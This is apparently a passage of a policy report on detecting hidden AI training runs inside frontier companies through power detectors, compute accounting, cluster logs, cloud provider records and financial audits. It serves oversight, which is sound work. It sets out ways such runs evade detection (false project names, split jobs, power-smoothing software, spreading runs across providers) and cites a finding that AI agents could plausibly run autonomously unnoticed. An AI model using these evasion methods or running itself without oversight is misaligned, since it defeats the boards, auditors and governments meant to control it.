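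The detector therefore works well only if the list of permitted activities is complete and the recordings of them contain no training. When Kimpson left one permitted activity out of the recordings, the detector raised constant alarms about it, which is a nuisance but at least shows that the list needs correcting. When the recordings included some training, the detector raised no alarm about hidden training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must supervise the recordings and periodically test the detector with work it should flag. A company's auditors could do the same by arranging a harmless training job under a false name and checking whether anyone reports it.

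A good list of permitted activities would be hard to produce in a real AI company. Kimpson's list contained three activities, and he used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 4,000 times fewer than the largest model in Rahman and Tajdari's inference tests. Researchers at a frontier company start new kinds of experiment every day, and a new experiment has no earlier recording to compare it with. Recordings also go out of date. In one check, comparison with a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

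*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a broader approach called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors use various methods to confirm as many entries as they can. The operator then tries to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

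This works better for larger runs. Over 100 days at Anthropic, auditors could rule out the large run by confirming a little more than 86% of the fleet's chip-hours, but they would have to confirm more than 99.7% to rule out the small one. A retraining job of 280,000 chip-hours would use about 0.01% of the total, and probably no register is accurate enough to rule that out. Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so even an honestly described job can use more computing than its description implies.

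Their most thorough way to confirm an entry is to repeat part of the job on trusted machines, with the same code and data, and check that the result matches. This is very difficult between governments, because the code and the weights are among the most valuable secrets a country might have. It should be easier, in principle, for a company's internal auditors, because their own employer owns the code. Repeating the job would also show whether a run on the approved list is training the approved model, which no power measurement can show. But the auditors would need access to the project's compartment, and the people running a secret project would have strong reasons to refuse it.

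Most large computing centres already have a rough version of the register, because their schedulers log who ran each job. An auditor can rely on these logs only if the people who want to hide a run can't alter them or approve their own entries.

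## Records kept inside a computing cluster, and hidden jobs they exposed

A chief executive could order someone to edit the scheduler's log, the obvious place to look for a hidden run. But a large job also leaves traces in systems that other teams use for tasks such as deciding who may use which chips, managing storage or replacing broken machines, and an edited log would no longer match those traces.

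### From request to finished model

Companies arrange these records differently, but any large run has to go through roughly the same steps. One example is the four engineers' small run discussed earlier, of 10²⁵ FLOP on 3,300 H100s over 100 days.

The engineers first need permission to use the chips. Cluster managers usually give each team a quota, the number of chips it may occupy at once, and a team that needs more has to apply. Four people asking for 3,300 chips would have to state a project, dates and a reason, and a manager would have to agree. This puts the false project name in the company's records. The chief executive can approve the request personally or tell the manager to ask no questions, but either way somebody may later have to explain the approval.

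When the job starts, the scheduler logs who submitted it, under what name, and which machines it occupies. It also reserves those machines, so other users looking for free capacity can often see that a project has taken 3,300 of them. Scattering the job around the cluster would make it less visible but slower, because the chips work best close together. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the servers in the largest jobs sit together and can make up most of a data centre. The engineers could submit the run as ten smaller jobs with different names, but the ten would start, stall and stop at the same moments, unlike unrelated jobs.

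The job then reads its training text from the company's storage. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each word fragment the model reads. A model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, would therefore read about four trillion fragments in 10²⁵ FLOP. At four bytes per fragment, that is 16 terabytes, too little for anyone to notice. The file names are more revealing, because storage systems can log which account opened which file, and a job that is supposedly writing new text has no obvious reason to open the company's whole collection of pre-training text.

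The job writes far more than it reads. It regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume from there after a crash. According to Choukse and colleagues, a checkpoint contains the weights and sometimes also the working values of the training algorithm. The usual algorithm keeps two such values per weight, so with the weight itself there are three numbers of four bytes each, and a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model takes up almost 5 terabytes. If the job saves one every hour for 100 days, it writes about 12 petabytes, some 700 times as much as it reads. The engineers would delete old checkpoints, but all of that data would still pass through equipment that the storage team looks after. They would also have to keep the last checkpoint, because it is the trained model.

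Checkpoints are necessary because hardware and software often fail during long runs. Suppose that each chip, together with the cables and server parts it depends on, breaks down once every five years on average. The small run would then have nearly two breakdowns a day. The large run, with its 167,000 chips, would have more than 90 a day, or one every 16 minutes.

Each breakdown normally produces a ticket, which is a request for a technician to find and repair the machine. If the job doesn't restart by itself, monitoring software also pages the engineer on call, often at night. The four engineers could keep everyone else off the on-call rota. Each would then deal with about 45 breakdowns in 100 days, which would be tiring but possible. In the large run, each would deal with 23 a day.

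Better software can reduce how often staff are paged, but someone still has to go to the rack and replace failed parts. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta plans and runs one of its AI sites, and the planning assumes training software that copes well with chip failures.

The easiest way to hide the run is to give it a false project name and leave the cluster's other records alone. Tickets, pages and storage reports tend to take the project's name from the scheduler or the original request, so the false name would appear throughout and look well documented. To test it, an auditor would need to check which files the job opened, how much it saved and whether its machines worked in step. To falsify that evidence, the engineers would need help from the people who administer storage and repairs, each of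 whom would then know part of the secret.

### Power swings that site operators can see

The people who run the building can separately see a job's power draw rise and fall. Choukse and colleagues, using readings from real training jobs at Microsoft, put these swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. The swings recur at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, and they are visible in the rack, in the data centre and on the public grid. Power also drops while the job saves a checkpoint, so a detailed enough power record might let someone count the saves.

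How visible a run's power swings are depends heavily on its size. Meta's site draws 150 megawatts and has about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in five buildings. Ardestani and colleagues write that the swings become substantial for the whole site when a considerable majority of the chips work on one pre-training job. The large run would clearly meet that condition, since it would need about 66,000 GB200s, or 80% of the site. The small run would need about 1,300, nearly all the chips fed by one of the site's 60 main switchboards, which feed about 1,400 each. An electrician watching that switchboard might see its load pulse, but the pulse would be only a megawatt or two of the site's 150.

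Site operators increasingly remove these power swings because the swings can damage equipment. Meta's engineers wrote a small program that gives a chip pointless calculations whenever it would otherwise be idle. The program can make a GB200 draw almost 800 watts, slows training by less than 3%, and can be switched on with a single setting. It completely removed the swings in a job that spanned the site. Choukse and colleagues built a similar program that reduced speed by less than 5%. *EasyRider* proposes changing the rack's power supply instead, so that a sudden 80% drop in power would reach the grid as a gradual decline over tens of seconds.

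This makes hidden training harder to find with a power meter on the building. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector would have made training far more expensive. Meta's program costs almost nothing by comparison, and it wouldn't look suspicious, since companies now have good reasons to run something like it all the time. The detector might still work on a smoothed site, because Meta's engineers were trying to protect the power supply, and fluctuations too small to harm an electrical transformer may be big enough to measure. But an auditor couldn't assume that.

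Outsiders have also noticed the swings in power. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports linking AI data centres to grid oscillations of about one cycle a second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that utilities have begun to flag fast oscillations as a threat to reliability. In January 2019, according to Choukse and colleagues, an unstable power-plant unit in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the unit went out of service. The power draw of the large run on H100s could swing by more than half that amount.

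A utility that complained would learn only that a very large synchronised job was running, which the company might freely admit. The company's power forecasts are potentially more useful to an auditor. Choukse and colleagues explain that utilities compare a customer's planned and actual power use every 5 to 15 minutes and may charge penalties for large differences, so someone at the company has to predict how much power the site will use. If a hidden run replaced other work, the forecast would still be roughly right, but if it ran on chips that were supposed to be idle, the site would use more power than forecast and the forecaster would want to know why.

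Power management can also cause problems for a job with a false label. When a switchboard or panel at Meta's site reaches about 97% of its limit, a program called Dimmer reduces the power of the chips connected to it. Dimmer gets the size of each job from the scheduler and tries to spare the largest ones. A hidden run split into small jobs would have its power reduced early, and a reduction on one panel would slow the entire run. The engineers could accept the delay or ask for a higher priority, but they would need to give the operators a reason for the request.

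### Why scarce chips create witnesses

Teams that don't get the chips they asked for have a strong reason to find out who did. An auditor has to decide to look for a hidden run, but a researcher whose experiment has waited three weeks will look at the queue anyway. If a project that prepares text for next year's product is holding 3,300 chips, that researcher may know enough to say that it should need fewer than half that many.

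Chips are scarce enough for this to happen often. Safety research at Anthropic competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people, according to an Indian Express report based on Reuters' reading of the company's draft prospectus. At Meta, power has become scarcer than chips. Ardestani and colleagues write that the computing capacity lost when power goes unused costs the company more than the electricity bill, so its engineers try to use every megawatt of a fixed supply.

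AI companies have published little about how they divide their computing, but what they have published shows that they sort it by purpose. The Indian Express, citing an Anthropic blog post, reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work got 6% of the computing Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the computing for research driven by AI systems. To calculate these figures, Anthropic had to decide what counted as research, what counted as safety and which work AI was driving. A company that can do this for one week could do it for every week, and an internal auditor could ask for the list of projects behind the percentages.

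Rounding could still hide the small run. Tom's Hardware's estimate implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Two-thirds of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 790,000 H100-equivalents. A share rounded to the nearest whole percent can be off by half a point, or nearly 4,000 chips, which is more than the small run needs. The large run would be about a fifth of the total, more than three times the whole safety share, so somebody would have to invent a very big project to account for it.

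An outside estimate of the spending leaves a larger gap. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The two totals may cover different things, but the difference of about $530 million would pay for more than thirty runs the size of the small one.

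Colleagues are better placed than outsiders to detect a hidden run, but they may learn only that chips are missing, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. A chief executive can tell them that another project has priority and that its purpose is confidential, or quiet them with more chips if only a few complain. This could hide a small run that displaced one team, but a large run would displace dozens of teams at once and leave no spare chips to give them.

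### Jobs hidden from the owner of the machine

People have secretly used other people's large computers before, most famously to mine cryptocurrency. Mining a currency such as bitcoin means doing enormous numbers of calculations for a chance to earn new coins, and it is profitable for the miner if somebody else pays for the machine and the electricity. Secret mining resembles a hidden training run in that an authorised user runs an undeclared job on equipment meant for something else.

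The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation told Congress in March 2014 about a researcher who had mined bitcoins on supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth $8,000 to $10,000. Both universities found that he had worked remotely and might have tried to hide his activity, for example by reaching one of the machines through a site in Europe. He said he had been conducting tests, but neither university had authorised any. He lost his access and was suspended from all federal funding. The inspector general learned of the case from reports it received, and its account doesn't mention how long the mining lasted.

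This was more than a quarter of the $560,000 cost of the retraining job worked out earlier. Someone hiding a training run would most likely give the same excuse as the researcher, since testing is a normal use of a research computer. The researcher's excuse failed because somebody could check whether a test had been approved. At an AI company, the person hiding the run might be able to supply that approval.

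Harvard had a similar case in the same year. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email in which an assistant dean wrote that someone had set up a mining operation on the university's Odyssey cluster "consuming significant resources" to take part in a contest. Harvard permanently banned the user from its research computers. Officials declined to comment, so the article does not establish who noticed the mining or how long it had gone on. A researcher who invested in dogecoin thought several days of mining might have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

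The Russian case is the most useful because a court established the dates. Three employees of the nuclear centre at Sarov, where the Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapon, mined cryptocurrency on the centre's computers from May to September 2017. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), they worked mostly at night on machines that nobody was using and caused $17,700 of damage. One went to prison for three years and three months, another got a suspended sentence, and the third was fined.

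The centre announced the case in February 2018. The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* explains that the centre's supercomputers were on a network cut off from the internet. Miners need a connection to claim their coins, and ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for ‘Bitcoin Mining Plot’* reports that the attempt to connect one of the machines to the internet brought in the security department. If the attempt came towards the end of the mining, the group had been using the computers at one of Russia's most closely guarded sites for about four months, longer than the 100 days the small run would take.

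The miners used idle machines, so no colleague went short. A frontier AI company tries to have no idle machines, which would make a training run harder to conceal than the mining was. But a training run needs no connection to the outside world, so it would not set off the alarm that exposed the Sarov group. Its product is a file that can stay on the company's own storage until someone wants to use it.

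A case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, came closer to model training, although the hidden activity was alleged sabotage. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen) reports that the company dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued him, accusing him of tampering with code to disrupt a team's training work. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing. According to the company's disciplinary notice, he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources, which suggests that people inside these companies can feel strongly about their share. Mo and Goh (2024) add that ByteDance described rumours of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses in the millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated".

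According to the trade site People Matters, the company says it found the intern through an internal review prompted by disruptions in training. None of these reports gives the time between the first disruption and the discovery. The company also claimed that he altered his colleagues' model weights and attended the meetings where they tried to diagnose the problem, then used what he heard to improve his methods. If that's true, the case shows how much easier it would be for a chief executive to hide something, since the investigators would report to them and they could ask for a summary instead of sitting in on the meetings under a pretext.

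The intern was caught because he damaged other people's work, and a hidden run that damaged nothing would not trigger the same review. A hidden job also need not involve a person. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly could have started running on their own without humans knowing.

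We can't tell from these cases how often hidden jobs are discovered, because miners who were never caught don't appear in court records or newspapers, and those who were caught may have been clumsier. In every case, somebody else was in charge of the machine, so the managers wanted to find the culprit and could consult records that the culprit didn't control. If the chief executive is hiding the run, a complaint about missing chips or a technician's question about an odd job will normally go up the management chain to the chief executive, unless somebody takes it directly to the board.

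## Cloud contracts and what the provider can see

If an AI company trains a hidden model on rented chips, the cloud provider has records of the run. The AI company's chief executive can't edit those records or reassign the provider's staff. Whether the records would expose the run depends on what the provider measures and whom it would tell.

### Ways of buying computing

The simplest way to get chips is to rent them by the hour and pay for the hours used. A frontier company can't rely on this, because tens of thousands of chips may not be available when it needs them. Instead, it reserves whole clusters for years ahead, often on take-or-pay terms, under which it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

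A company can also lease a building and control what happens inside. In July 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed that Anthropic had leased about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. Chips can be leased separately. A financing company has taken on about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions reports that they will go to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The richest companies can own both the building and the machines.

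| Arrangement | What the supplier can normally measure | Does the bill follow use? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud chips by the hour | Chips, hours, power, network traffic | Yes |
| Reserved cloud cluster | The same | Not within the reserved amount |
| Leased chips | How many chips it owns and whether the rent arrives | No |
| Leased building | Power, cooling, people coming and going | Usually only for electricity |
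| Owned building and chips | Nothing, though the utility meters the power | Only for electricity |

### What the provider records

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list what cloud providers know about a job. Customers must reserve servers in advance, specifying how many they want, what kind and for how long. To maintain the equipment, providers also log the traffic between servers, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and the energy used. Some record how hard each chip and its memory are working. They don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

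Customers can also encrypt the files they store, and recent Nvidia chips have a confidential computing mode meant to hide a job's contents from whoever runs the machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would hold out against a well-resourced government, but most cloud technicians wouldn't try as hard to break the protection. Encryption doesn't hide how many chips a job uses, how long it runs, how much power it draws or how much traffic it generates. Providers could learn a good deal from this information, but Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that they generally say they don't monitor what their customers run.

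Suppose the four engineers did the small run on a rented cluster. The provider's logs would show 3,300 chips busy for 100 days, constantly exchanging data with one another and hardly any with the outside world. An engineer at the provider who looked at the logs would probably recognise training, but she wouldn't find it odd, because training models is the customer's business. She wouldn't know that the customer had budgeted the job as writing text for next year's product. The people who have the budget would notice the mismatch if they saw the logs, but they don't have access to them.

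The provider's logs are harder to falsify than the company's own. Rahman and Tajdari's detector works only if nobody has tampered with the chip readings. They point out that a customer who rents chips controls the software running on them but not the underlying operating system or the hardware, whereas an owner controls all of these. A chief executive could order an employee to falsify the readings at the company's own site, but would need an accomplice at Amazon to falsify them at an Amazon site. The advantage shrinks if the customer rents bare machines and installs its own operating system.

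Renting also removes some witnesses. Technicians who kept replacing failed parts on the company's own cluster would come to know a large run well, but on a rented cluster the provider's technicians do this work. They know which machine failed and which customer was using it, but have no reason to know the project's name or to wonder whether anyone approved it.

### Why the bill gives nothing away

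Anthropic's draft prospectus shows how much of a frontier company's spending can be fixed in advance. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. The Journal put all the cloud agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and reported that Anthropic can't cancel most of them.

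Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for the chips it reserves whether or not it uses them. A company that has reserved 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour owes about $1.75 billion a year, and that doesn't change if four engineers use 3,300 of them for a hidden run. Under a pay-by-the-hour contract, the same run would add $16 million to the invoices, and somebody in finance might ask what it was for. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the hidden run would also improve the company's utilisation figures.

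The commitments also make any single run look small. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The large run, at $0.8 billion, would be between 1% and 2% of that, compared with about 9% of the bill for the first half of 2026.

Some contracts are less rigid. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, but capefearadvisors reports that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The fee doesn't depend on what the machines do, but a finance chief who can end the contract has a reason to ask each month what the company gets for the money. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing of 2 November 2026, estimates another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Some of these payments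 might rise with use, in which case the bills would be better evidence of how much computing the company used.

### Many suppliers and their filings

Google and Amazon each have about a quarter of the $450 billion, and Microsoft has 7%. Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX and the cloud companies Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave, so it has at least seven suppliers. None of them can see Anthropic's total computing, so none can tell whether a job uses a large share of it. OpenAI relied much more on one supplier in 2025, when about half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

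Using many suppliers hides less than one might expect, because a training run works best in one place and the supplier that hosts it sees all of it. But even a supplier with all of the company's business wouldn't have the company's list of approved runs.

Suppliers reveal some details in their own financial filings. By capefearadvisors' count, 999 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1 January and 17 July 2026 named Anthropic, which had not yet published any filing of its own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but SpaceX's prospectus gave the monthly fee and TeraWulf's filing described the lease. Regulators push for more disclosure, and in May 2026 SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement itself.

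The largest contracts are the hardest to find this way. Google's deal appears in its accounts only as part of a total of hundreds of billions of dollars. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind the leased chips and named Anthropic in a press release, but called it only "a customer" in its filing. CoreWeave announced its contract, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but didn't name Anthropic in any of its 2026 filings.

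Suppliers' filings would help a suspicious director most if the chief executive had secretly rented a cluster or a building, because the supplier has to inform its own shareholders and might disclose a deal that the board never approved. An executive would be safer hiding a run on capacity the directors already know about, since the filings show what customers buy but not what they compute.

### Proposals to make providers keep watch

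Researchers who want governments to oversee AI have long seen cloud providers as a convenient way to do it. Egan argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that governments can regulate rented computing more flexibly and precisely than chip exports. A seller loses control of a chip after shipping it, but a cloud provider can monitor how a customer uses it and cut off access.

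Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed this into a proposal for providers to keep records, verify what customers report and sometimes enforce the rules. They expected some customers to engage in what they call structuring, which means splitting a training run among providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. A provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, but providers would have to share information to spot one split among them, and sharing it raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

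Heim and colleagues thought that a customer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and would find it even harder to use them all unnoticed. That makes sense for an outsider with no existing suppliers, but Anthropic's executives already have at least seven, all of which expect the company to run large jobs.

### Can providers detect a split run?

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers can detect large training runs, mostly with records they already keep. To avoid detection, a customer can train with one provider for a while and then move the half-trained model to another. It can also train copies of the model with several providers at once and combine them at intervals, or disguise the work as something else, such as a weather simulation.

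Their method first checks each job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its servers. If all three exceed a threshold, the job counts as training, and if only one or two do, it counts as possible training. They argue that customers can't hide training behind fake activity, because that can only add to these numbers. The method then collects a customer's suspect jobs from every provider and adds together those that follow one another, as well as those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

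The method relies heavily on its speed limit, which Seferis and Fist would set so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train, by which time better ones would exist. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 800 to 1,100 H100s at peak speed. The small run's 3,300 chips would easily exceed it. But Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, had room for about 360 jobs of that size, so the method would flag much of what the company does. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, partly because so few companies can train frontier models, and they have in mind a regulator who wants to know about every large run. An auditor looking for one unauthorised run at an AI company would learn little from the flags, because many of the company's authorised jobs would be flagged too.

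Their argument is also theoretical, and it depends on how much data the separate parts of a run must exchange. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on how such methods affect regulation, reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised its parts only once every 38 minutes. If a model with 405 billion weights did this for 100 days, using four bytes per weight, each site would send about 6 petabytes. Compression could reduce this a lot. But Seferis and Fist note that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so even a much smaller flow would look suspicious, especially at regular intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* counters that the developer could vary the intervals, and that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

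Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently, as when a developer trains separate components of a model and merges them at the end. Nobody had shown this at frontier scale. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. Those models are at most about a fortieth the size of a 405-billion-weight model, but Ansari warns that if such methods keep scaling, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

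Splitting a run among cloud providers would do little to help an executive hide it from colleagues. Dividing the large run equally among seven providers would reduce it to about 24,000 chips at each, so fewer people at any one site would be left without chips, but the company would lose just as much capacity overall. The engineers would also need to make the job work on several providers' systems, perhaps on different kinds of chip, and explain why so much data was moving between them.

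### What American law requires

From October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025, an executive order required American developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The large run would have been five times that threshold, and the small run a tenth of it. Because the order relied on developers to report their own runs, an executive with a secret run would have had to report himself.

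Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to check who their customers are, a practice banks call "know your customer". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) disagrees. It wrote in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify customers or share the information with the government, although they probably collect some of it anyway.

Newer measures are mainly intended to stop China from renting chips that it can't buy. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that in June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of a chip as an export. Tan explains that providers could then have to verify buyers and end users. According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, the House passed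 this bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightens controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

None of this is designed to catch a secret run inside an American company. Identity checks expose customers who lie about who they are, so even the most thorough check Amazon could run on Anthropic would only confirm that the customer was Anthropic. In the case of the four engineers, the company is genuine and the lie is about who inside it approved the job.

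Tan also suggests auditing any renter who exceeds a certain amount of computing. If a government applied this to everyone, it wouldn't depend on the customer's nationality. The threshold would have to be low to catch the small run. Tan describes a Shanghai company, INF Tech, that rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and considers this enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. The small run would need even fewer, about 1,300 GB200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

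### Suppliers with a stake in the customer

Anthropic's largest suppliers also own part of it. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it recorded a $12.3 billion gain that came mostly from its Anthropic shares. Google is a shareholder too. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

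If Amazon's staff found something strange, reporting it could endanger a $110 billion contract and an investment worth billions. Amazon could raise the matter privately, but its usual contacts at Anthropic ultimately answer to the chief executive. Amazon's shares wouldn't help much either, because Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

Some suppliers are also competitors. Google makes the Gemini models, and SpaceX is run by Elon Musk, whose xAI makes Grok. A competitor has the expertise to interpret the logs and a strong reason to look at them. But the customer knows this and will insist on strict privacy terms. A provider that spied on one AI company would also drive away the others, and an executive accused of hiding a run could dismiss the provider's allegations as an attack by a rival.

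A board could avoid most of these difficulties by getting the records directly from the provider. A contract could require the provider to send its figures for chips, hours and power to the company's internal auditors or audit committee, who could compare them with the approved projects. The provider wouldn't have to interpret anything or accuse anyone, and it would reveal nothing to outsiders. A small run would still be hard to find among totals, so the auditors would need figures for each job or each block of machines.

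### Sites without an outside witness

A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no outside provider keeping records. When Anthropic trains a model at Colossus, SpaceX holds an independent record. If Musk's own engineers train one there, they and the people who keep the logs ultimately work for him, and the only outside record would be the electricity meter.

Leased buildings are only slightly better for catching a hidden run. The large run on H100s would draw 230 megawatts, more than half the capacity Anthropic has leased in Kentucky, so the landlord would almost certainly notice it. But the landlord would have no reason to care, since Anthropic leased the site to use that much power. As Anthropic moves work to leased sites and leased chips, cloud providers will hold logs for a smaller share of what it does.

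Scher and Thiergart, writing about treaties between governments, describe checks that might replace the provider's records. Inspectors could visit a site, count the chips and install cameras, and the operator could keep its own register of chip activity. They also favour interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have a long history in arms control and can test claims that meters can't. In 2024, most of their more technical methods still needed years of development, but physical inspection could start at once. Inside a company, inspectors would need the right to enter the building and question staff without the chief executive's permission, and only the board or a government could give them that right.

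## Budgets, financial audits and the new audits of AI developers

Every large company already has outside accountants who audit its books and may read its records and question its staff. Compute is the biggest expense at an AI company, so these auditors have to look at it, and a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars should appear somewhere in the records they read.

Anthropic is the easiest example because it has published so much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes it as the first stand-alone developer of frontier AI to list its shares. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, amended it twice in November, and has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November.

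### From contract to accounts

Spending on compute starts with a contract, and the board would normally have to approve a large one. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic had by 10 November committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Directors who approve such a contract are approving a number of chips for a number of years, not the jobs that will run on them.

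The supplier then sends invoices. Before paying one, a finance clerk usually checks that it matches the contract and that the company received what it is paying for, which for rented chips means that the supplier made them available. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic records the expense "as compute becomes available to us". According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), about 80% of the commitments in an earlier draft of the prospectus were non-cancellable or take-or-pay, so most of the cost is fixed before anyone decides what the chips will do.

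Next, the accountants divide the cost among the lines of the income statement. Inference for paying customers goes into cost of revenue, while training, experiments and the staff's own use of Claude go into research and development. The accountants can't do this from the invoices, because the same chip may do both kinds of work in one day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of the million Amazon chips then running Claude did inference, and that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs when customers returned in the morning. Splitting the cost of such a chip is the only step in the accounts that depends on the engineers' scheduler logs, which record which project used the chip and for how long.

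Each month, finance staff compare spending with the budget and ask about the differences, called variances. A hidden run on reserved chips wouldn't change total spending, but it could cause a variance if the company charges each project for the chips it uses, since the small run would add $16 million to some project's account. If the four engineers used a real project's name, its manager would see a charge for work she never ordered. They would do better to invent a project with its own budget, which the chief executive could approve.

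A large run could also lead to an invoice indirectly, by using chips that customers need. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys extra compute at short notice and at a higher price. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on this extra compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. If the large run had taken chips away from customers that summer, and Anthropic had replaced them at October's rental price, the replacements would have cost about $1.1 billion, nearly twice the loss. A finance chief who has to explain a loss to the board will want to know where that money went and, if told that research used more compute than planned, which research used it.

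### What the auditors check

Auditors can't check everything, so they test samples, often choosing items by value so that larger ones are more likely to be picked. Suppose an auditor picked one dollar in every $100 million of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 and examined the items containing those 90 or so dollars. A $16 million invoice would have a 16% chance of being examined. But the small run has no separate invoice, because its cost is part of a much larger monthly bill for capacity. An auditor who picked that bill would find a real supplier, a valid contract and chips that had been available as promised.

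The auditors would probably also test how the company split the bill between research and serving customers, because investors care about the cost of the latter. American audit standards require them to check that reports the company produces for the audit are accurate and complete. So an auditor might pick some jobs from the usage report and ask for evidence that they served customers or did research. If the hidden run were among them, its record would correctly list it as research.

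At the end of an audit, the auditors must tell the audit committee about the main risks they saw, any errors that management declined to correct, and any difficulty in getting information. They must report fraud by senior managers directly to the committee, whatever the amount. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, the audit committee of a listed company hires the auditor and must have a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. It can also pay for its own lawyers and advisers without asking the chief executive.

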